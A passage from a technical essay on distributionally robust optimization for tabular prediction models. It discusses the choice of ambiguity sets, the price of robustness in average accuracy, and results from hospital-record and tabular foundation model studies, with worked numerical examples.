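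A missing feature can therefore matter more than the choice of ambiguity set. Without the language feature, the set would have to allow the outcome to change among people with identical records, and in the worst case that change could occur in any group. Once the feature is in the data, marginal DRO can protect against a change in the share of English speakers while keeping the outcome's dependence on English fixed. If adding the feature removes most of the performance drop, marginal DRO may not be needed.

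This example covers only one pair of populations, and it is unusually clear. The census already recorded how well people spoke English, so the fix required no new data collection. A hospital whose records omit diet or smoking would have to start asking patients, and might still not find the variable that matters. The tree can identify the people for whom a relevant variable is missing, but someone with local knowledge has to work out what that variable is.

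### Why not train on the target data instead?

Choosing features by comparing populations requires data from more than one population, and a modeller could train on those data directly. This objection is strong when there is a single target with many labelled records, because ordinary training on those records would prepare the model for the actual population instead of a worst case. Namkoong suggests that better target data and better features may be more effective than a better algorithm. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular $Y|X$-Shifts* (2024) also focuses on adapting to the target, and describes DRO as ineffective against real shifts in tabular data.

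Choosing covariates for marginal DRO takes much less information than training, however, because it requires only covariates from the target, not outcomes. *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* (2023) notes that a modeller may have only summary statistics for a few variables, or records of basic ones such as age and gender. Its method changes those variables to match the target, then uses a generative model to fill in the rest, keeping their conditional distribution given the basic variables the same as in the original data. A modeller could test several ambiguity sets on these synthetic populations before collecting any outcomes. The tests would miss any change in that conditional distribution.

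To detect Y|X-shifts, the modeller needs outcomes, but perhaps not many. With 50 labelled people in each of five income bands, an outcome rate of 40% has a standard error of about 7 points in each band, so a change of 20 points would usually stand out. The same 250 records would be a small sample for training a new model with dozens of features.

The case for selecting features is strongest when a model will face many future populations. Suppose a lender has 200 labelled loans from each of five towns and plans to expand to thirty more. It can't train on loans from the new towns, because it won't know for years who repays. It could use group DRO with the five towns as groups, but that covers only mixtures of those towns. If the default rate among people on low incomes runs from 10% to 20% across the five towns, no mixture of them has a rate of 25%, but an ambiguity set that lets the default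 rate at a given income shift can include it. The lender uses the five towns to learn what kind of shift to allow, and the set covers somewhat larger shifts of that kind.

The lender can check whether its choice of features works in a new town by leaving out each of the five towns in turn. It selects the features and trains the DRO model on the other four towns, then tests the model on the one left out. If ordinary training does just as well on the towns left out, the lender has little reason to use the ambiguity set. This check also avoids the main weakness of the two case studies, which used the same populations to choose the variables and to test the models.

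Selecting features from past shifts still can't protect against a new kind of shift, and a few past populations are weak evidence that a feature is stable. If a feature shifts in a quarter of all moves and the moves are independent, there is about a 24% chance that it won't shift in any of five past moves. With twenty past moves, that chance falls to 0.3%. Few organisations have twenty, and moves that all start from the same place provide less evidence than the same number of independent moves.

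Domain knowledge can fill part of this gap, particularly for changes an organisation makes itself. A hospital's rate of test ordering may have been steady for ten years, so past data rank it among the most stable variables. If the hospital plans to introduce routine testing next spring, test ordering should still be one of the features that define the ambiguity set.

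## What does robustness cost on average, and how can the cost be reduced?

The price of robustness is the average performance under the nominal distribution that a modeller gives up by choosing a robust model over the ERM model. The gain is the improvement under the shifts that the modeller cares about. Tsang and Shehadeh point out that researchers have no agreed way to measure conservatism. Some use the size of the ambiguity set, and others use the worst-case loss. The price and the gain instead measure how the chosen model performs in populations that could occur.

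### The break-even point

Compare the four-cell classifier with a new flat one that errs on 22% of people in every cell. If a share a of the population is old and a share s lives in the south, the original classifier's error, in per cent, is

$$5+20a+10s.$$

Both shares are one half in the training population, which gives 20%, so the flat classifier does 2 points worse there. If only the age mix changes, the flat classifier is better once old people make up more than 60% of the population. If only the region mix changes, it is better once more than 70% of the population is in the south.

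Whether the price is worth paying also depends on how likely these shifts are. In a clinic where everybody is old, the original classifier errs 30% of the time, so the flat one gains 8 points. If deployment will bring either the training mix or an all-old clinic, the flat classifier has the lower expected error when the chance of the clinic exceeds

$$\frac{\text{price}}{\text{price}+\text{gain}}=\frac{2}{2+8}=20\%.$$

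For an entirely southern population the gain is only 3 points, and the break-even chance is 40%.

We can apply the same formula to some of the earlier image results. On Waterbirds, group DRO lowered average accuracy by 4.6 points and raised worst-group accuracy by 28 points, so it breaks even if there is a 14% chance that the population will consist only of the worst group. On CelebA, plain CVaR training lowered average accuracy by about 12 points and raised worst-group accuracy by about 12 points, so it breaks even at a chance of about 50%.

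A 2-point increase in average error can include much larger changes for particular groups. The flat classifier lowers the error by 13 points among old southerners and by 3 among old northerners, but raises it by 7 among young southerners and by 17 among young northerners. A hospital that could use the flat classifier for old patients and the original for young ones would have an average error of only 16%, with no cell above 22%. The trade-off exists only because one classifier has to serve everybody. With enough data, a flexible model such as a tree ensemble can often learn this kind of distinction, which leaves less for a robust method to improve.

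### A small radius as a penalty on variable losses

For a small f-divergence ball, a simple approximation shows what DRO trades for average performance. The weights average 1, so reweighting raises the expected loss by the covariance between the weights and the losses. A covariance is at most the product of the two standard deviations. In a small KL ball of radius ρ, the weights' standard deviation can be at most about √(2ρ), so

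$$\sup_Q \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]\;\approx\;\mathbb{E}_P[\ell]+\sqrt{2\rho\,\mathrm{Var}_P(\ell)} .$$

DRO then minimizes the mean loss plus a penalty on the standard deviation of the losses. For a classifier with an error of 20%, the standard deviation of the 0-1 loss is 0.4. At a radius of 0.01, the approximation gives a worst-case error of 25.7%, compared with an exact figure of 25.8%. At the radius of 0.223 used earlier, it gives 47% instead of the exact 50%.

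The penalty can change the choice of model even at a very small radius. In the earlier log-loss example, ERM chose a confident model that was badly wrong about one person in ten over a more cautious one. With a KL radius of only about 0.0025, DRO already chooses the cautious model. At that radius, the worst-case distribution raises the share of people with the high loss only from 10% to about 12%.

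If the modeller can adjust a model gradually, a little robustness raises the average loss only slightly, because ERM starts at the lowest average loss and the average changes slowly near its minimum. Suppose a setting t raises the mean loss from 0.20 to 0.20 + t² and lowers the standard deviation from 0.40 to 0.40 − t. With a radius of 0.02, DRO picks t = 0.1, which raises the mean loss by 0.01 and lowers the standard deviation by 0.1. With a radius of 0.005, it picks t = 0.05, which gives a quarter of the increase in mean loss and half of the reduction in standard deviation. So a modeller who finds that a robust model's mean loss is too high should try a smaller radius before giving up on DRO.

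### When robust training improves the average too

ERM minimizes the average loss on a sample, so it can favor a model with highly variable losses whose sample average is low by luck. Suppose model A has a loss of 0.50 on every record, while model B has a mean loss of 0.52 and a standard deviation of 0.8. With 100 records, B's sample average has a standard error of 0.08, so about 40% of the time it falls below 0.50 and ERM picks the worse model. A radius of 0.005 makes the DRO penalty equal to one standard error. DRO then picks B only about 11% of the time, so its average loss in the population is lower than ERM's.

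The penalty can also make average performance worse. If B's true mean loss were 0.48, B would be the better model, but DRO would pick it only 23% of the time, compared with 60% for ERM. Robust training therefore improves average performance when the model with steadier losses is also the better one. The improvement comes mainly in small samples. With 10,000 records, ERM would pick B less than 1% of the time when B is the worse model, so DRO would have almost no mistakes to correct.

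### Hospital patients: a price with little gain

The 2021 study *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* covers five prediction tasks from three databases of hospital records, the largest with 212,140 patients. It groups patients by age, sex, or race and ethnicity. It compares ERM on all patients with separate models for each group, with training on equal numbers from each group, and with five versions of DRO over the groups.

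The ordinary model for predicting deaths in hospital had an AUC of 0.827, and DRO generally did not improve on it. DRO's one clear benefit was slightly better calibration among patients aged 75 to 89. When the groups were age bands, DRO increased the loss and the calibration error and lowered the AUC, particularly for younger patients.

One likely reason is that a group's loss can be high because its outcomes are hard to predict, even when the model fits well. About 0.6% of patients aged 30 to 44 died, compared with 4.1% of those aged 75 to 89. A model that gave everyone their group's death rate would have an average log loss of 0.04 in the younger group and 0.17 in the older one. Plain group DRO therefore concentrates on the oldest patients even if no model could predict their deaths much better. Of the five versions, the one that subtracts this baseline from each group's loss did the least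 damage in the age comparison. The researchers conclude that helping particular groups may require more data on them or less noisy prediction problems.

Training a separate model for each group rarely helped either, though it improved calibration in some groups. Separate models avoid the conflict between groups, but each is trained on fewer patients.

### Tabular foundation models: the set matters more than the radius

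Tabular foundation models, pretrained on many tables, predict outcomes for new records from a labelled table without the usual training. In *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, Kim, Jo and Chae (2026) tested whether DRO helps such models when the mix of groups changes. They used five datasets (on income, bank marketing, credit card default, online shopping and taxi rides) and census income data from three US states.

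Combining each of several yes-or-no attributes with the outcome gives four groups per attribute. Mean accuracy is the equally weighted average over the four groups, and worst accuracy is the accuracy of the least accurate group. Both are then averaged over the attributes. TabPFN is the foundation model, and the χ² set is an f-divergence set that limits the variance of the weights.

| Method | Five datasets, mean | Five datasets, worst | Moves between states, mean | Moves between states, worst |
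|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM (neural network) | 72.1 | 44.7 | 77.2 | 62.6 |
| XGBoost | 72.9 | 46.0 | 78.2 | 64.3 |
| CVaR set | 69.1 | 45.6 | 73.6 | 60.9 |
| χ² set | 70.0 | 47.8 | 73.4 | 60.9 |
| KL set | 69.0 | 43.2 | 74.8 | 61.2 |
| Group DRO with true group labels | 76.5 | 71.8 | 79.0 | 76.0 |
| TabPFN | 73.8 | 47.9 | 78.2 | 64.2 |
| TabPFN with DRO over estimated groups | 79.3 | 72.6 | 78.5 | 68.3 |

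On the five datasets, models trained with the three joint sets have a mean accuracy 2 to 3 points below the ERM network's, and their worst accuracy is between 1.5 points lower and 3 points higher. On shifts between states, they do worse than ERM on both measures. Kim and colleagues took the joint-set results from an earlier study, so small differences may reflect how each team trained its models. Still, these results give no evidence that the joint sets bring gains large enough to justify the loss in mean accuracy.

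Group DRO raises worst-group accuracy by 27 points on the five datasets, but a simpler method that also uses the true group labels does about as well. This method gives TabICL, a foundation model, equal numbers of examples from each group and involves no worst-case calculation. It reaches a worst-group accuracy of 72.0% and a mean accuracy of 80.1%.

The mean column does not measure the price of robustness as defined above, because it weights the four groups equally and they are not equally common in the training data. About 85% of the online shopping sessions end without a purchase. Suppose a classifier correctly classifies 98% of the sessions without a purchase and 55% of those with one. Its equal-weight mean is 76.5%, and its ordinary accuracy is about 92%. A robust classifier that gets 86% and 84% right, respectively, raises the equal-weight mean to 85% but lowers ordinary accuracy to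 about 86%. Several of the gains in the table could come with a similar drop in ordinary accuracy.

The most informative comparison changes only the training objective and keeps the model and data fixed. TabPFN predicts by giving each labelled record a weight and adding up the weights for each outcome. Kim and colleagues trained only a small network that adjusts these weights, which has 8,320 of the model's 53 million parameters. On the five datasets, training it with the ordinary average loss gave a worst accuracy of 47.3%. Training with a χ² ambiguity set gave 47.2% at the smallest radius they tried and between 37% and 38% at the larger radii. DRO over estimated groups gave 72.6%.

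This is strong evidence that the choice of set can matter a great deal. It is weaker evidence against small χ² sets, because even the smallest set in the test contained every subpopulation that made up at least 53% of the data, according to the formula for the radius. The variance approximation suggests that the best trade-offs may lie at much smaller radii.

To estimate the groups, Kim and colleagues clustered the records within each outcome by TabPFN's internal representation of them. This removes the need for group labels but relies on the clusters resembling the groups that matter. In Massachusetts they apparently didn't, and worst accuracy fell from 77.0% to 70.9% and mean accuracy from 83.0% to 80.0%. With the true groups, worst accuracy rose to 79.3%. Finer clusters can also hurt. On the five datasets, going from two to eight clusters per outcome lowered worst accuracy from 72.6% to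 61.4% and mean accuracy from 79.3% to 75.1%.

### Choosing the radius on held-out data

A modeller can choose the radius by average error or by worst-group error on held-out records. Suppose four radii give average errors of 20%, 20.3%, 21% and 24%, and worst-group errors of 35%, 31%, 28% and 27%. The first radius has the lowest average error but gives up all protection. The fourth has the lowest worst-group error, but it improves on the third by only 1 point while raising average error by 3 points. A modeller who decides in advance to accept an increase in average error of at most 1 point over the first radius would select the third, which keeps 7 of the 8 points of worst-group improvement. This method requires somebody to decide how large an increase is acceptable.

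The hospital study tested how the selection rule affects ordinary training. Choosing the model with the best worst-group AUC unexpectedly raised the overall AUC by about 0.007. It did not improve the worst group's AUC, and it made overall calibration worse. Noise may explain part of this, since a choice that depends on few deaths can easily go wrong. The database had 8,189 Black patients, of whom about 2% died, so a validation set with a tenth of the data would contain only about 16 deaths in that group.

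Worst-group selection also assumes that the groups in the validation data are the ones that matter in deployment. Kim and colleagues used estimated groups both to train and to select their model, and they saw a similar drop in worst accuracy when they moved it from Massachusetts to Michigan. They suggest that the drop occurred because the estimated groups did not match the true ones. Selecting by average performance avoids the assumption about groups but, like any cross-validation on the training population, does not account for shifts.

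### Mixing the ordinary and the robust objective

Tsang and Shehadeh propose a trade-off between the two objectives. The modeller picks a number θ between 0 and 1 and minimizes

$$(1-\theta)\,\mathbb{E}_{P}[\ell]+\theta\,\sup_{Q\in\mathcal U}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell].$$

This is ordinary DRO with a smaller set, which contains the mixtures (1 − θ)P + θQ for every Q in the original set. In each mixture, a share 1 − θ of the population is distributed like the training data, and only the remaining θ can follow the worst-case distribution.

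Suppose only age shifts in the four-cell example, with a smallest share of one quarter. The original classifier's worst-case error is 30%, so its combined score is 20 + 10θ, while the flat classifier scores 22. The flat classifier therefore has the lower score when θ exceeds 0.2, which matches the 20% break-even chance of an all-old clinic. A modeller can thus treat θ as a rough probability of the worst case, which is easier to discuss with a doctor or a lender than a divergence radius.

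Tsang and Shehadeh prove that the mixed sets always grow with θ if and only if the original set is star-shaped around the training distribution, meaning that whenever the set contains a distribution Q, it also contains every mixture of Q and the training distribution. KL balls have this property. The optimal value then moves continuously from that of ERM to that of DRO as θ increases. ERM tends to underestimate its model's loss on new data, whereas DRO often overestimates it. Tsang and Shehadeh show that under mild conditions some θ in between gives an unbiased estimate of the best achievable loss. That θ is hard to find because the modeller doesn't know the true distribution.

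As evidence from practice, they cite an earlier study of disaster relief, in which a mixed objective gave a less conservative plan than DRO and a better response after the disaster than a plan based on the data alone. The study covers a planning problem with one type of ambiguity set, so we can learn little from it about tabular prediction.

Mixing reduces the influence of the worst case but doesn't make it more realistic, so it can't correct a set that allows the wrong kind of shift. With 0-1 loss and a joint set, the average and worst-case terms both rank classifiers by their average error (until the worst-case error reaches its cap of 100%), so no θ can make DRO choose the flat classifier.

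### Limiting only the direction that raises the loss

A ball around the training distribution keeps every distribution in the set close to the data in all respects, including ones that barely affect the loss. Schuurmans and Patrinos (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization using Cost-Aware Ambiguity Sets*, instead constrain the distribution only along the direction in which the expected loss of a candidate model rises fastest. They assume that a record can take only finitely many values. If pᵢ is the probability of value i and vᵢ is the candidate's loss there, the set is

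$$\mathcal{A}=\Big\{p:\ \sum_i p_i v_i\le\bar v+(v_{\max}-v_{\min})\sqrt{\tfrac{\ln(1/\beta)}{2m}}\Big\},$$

where v̄ is the candidate's average loss on m records and 1 − β is the required confidence. The right-hand side is a standard upper confidence limit for an average.

If the original four-cell classifier is the candidate, its error rates in the cells are known, and 1,000 records are spread evenly over the cells, the cost-aware 95% limit is 20 + 30 × 0.039, or about 21.2%. A total-variation ball sized by a common formula for the same confidence gives 21.6%. With 100 cells and the same range of error rates, the cost-aware limit would still be 21.2%, but the ball's worst case could be as high as 25.7% because the ball has to cover estimation errors in all 100 cell shares.

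The set is large enough to include a population made up entirely of young northerners, because the candidate errs on only 5% of them. A model that erred on 60% of young northerners would have a worst-case error of at least 60%, so the method would reject it, however well it did elsewhere. The method thus favours models that resemble the candidate, and a poor candidate would make the result worse. The modeller must also fit the candidate on separate records, because the confidence limit holds only for losses that are fixed in advance.

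Schuurmans and Patrinos report that their solutions were substantially less conservative than those of existing DRO methods with the same guarantee. But the guarantee covers only sampling error. The limit approaches the candidate's average loss as the sample grows, so the set eventually gives almost no protection against distribution shift.

### Keeping the worst case close to realistic data

Another approach keeps the worst case realistic by letting a generative model produce it. Wen and Yang (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling*, use diffusion models, which learn to recover data from noise, and variational autoencoders, which learn to compress and reconstruct records. Each setting φ of such a model's parameters generates a distribution P_φ. The ambiguity set contains those distributions for which the model's reconstruction loss on the training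 data stays below a limit:

$$\mathcal U=\{P_\varphi:\ J(\varphi,P)\le\epsilon\}.$$

Training alternates between two steps. One changes the generator to produce records on which the predictor has a high loss, with a penalty if the reconstruction loss exceeds the limit. The other trains the predictor on the generated records. Wen and Yang prove that the limit on J also bounds the KL divergence of the training distribution from the generated one, up to terms that don't depend on φ.

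The usual KL ball bounds the divergence in the other direction, which rules out new records. The reversed divergence allows new records but heavily penalizes a worst-case distribution that makes the observed records very rare. This penalty alone would not keep the new records realistic, because a distribution of 90% training data and 10% nonsense has a reversed divergence of only −ln 0.9, or about 0.11. The method relies on the generator's structure to keep nonsense out, assuming that a generator that still reconstructs the training data well will produce mostly plausible records.

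Wen and Yang report that their method performed better on shifted data than other DRO methods in experiments on time-series forecasting and image classification. Tabular data about people may be harder, because a generator trained on few old southerners may produce unrealistic ones, and even a plausible record can combine a person's covariates with the wrong outcome. A modeller should inspect the generated records before training another model on them, given how much average accuracy tree models lost when Namkoong trained them on a KL worst case.

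### When a lower average is the right price

The break-even calculation treats every error as equally harmful. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the hospital will use the four-cell classifier in an all-old clinic and a 90% chance that the population will stay the same. The four-cell classifier's expected error is then 21%, compared with 22% for the flat classifier. But a 30% error rate in the all-old clinic might lead it to miss so many patients that it has to close its emergency service. If that extra harm is equivalent to more than 10 percentage points of error, the flat classifier is the better choice despite its higher expected error.

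A similar argument applies when the same people bear the errors every time. Old southerners have an error of 35% under the original classifier, and a good average result for everyone else doesn't compensate them. A hospital may reasonably decide that no group should face an error above 25% and accept an average error 2 points higher. It should then also disclose that the error for young northerners rises from 5% to 22%.

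Both arguments justify a robust model only if it brings a gain for somebody, in a population that could occur. DRO over age bands in the hospital study and joint DRO on the COMPAS data brought little or no such gain. Even a hospital or court that cares greatly about rare failures would have no reason to accept worse average performance from these models, because they don't prevent those failures.
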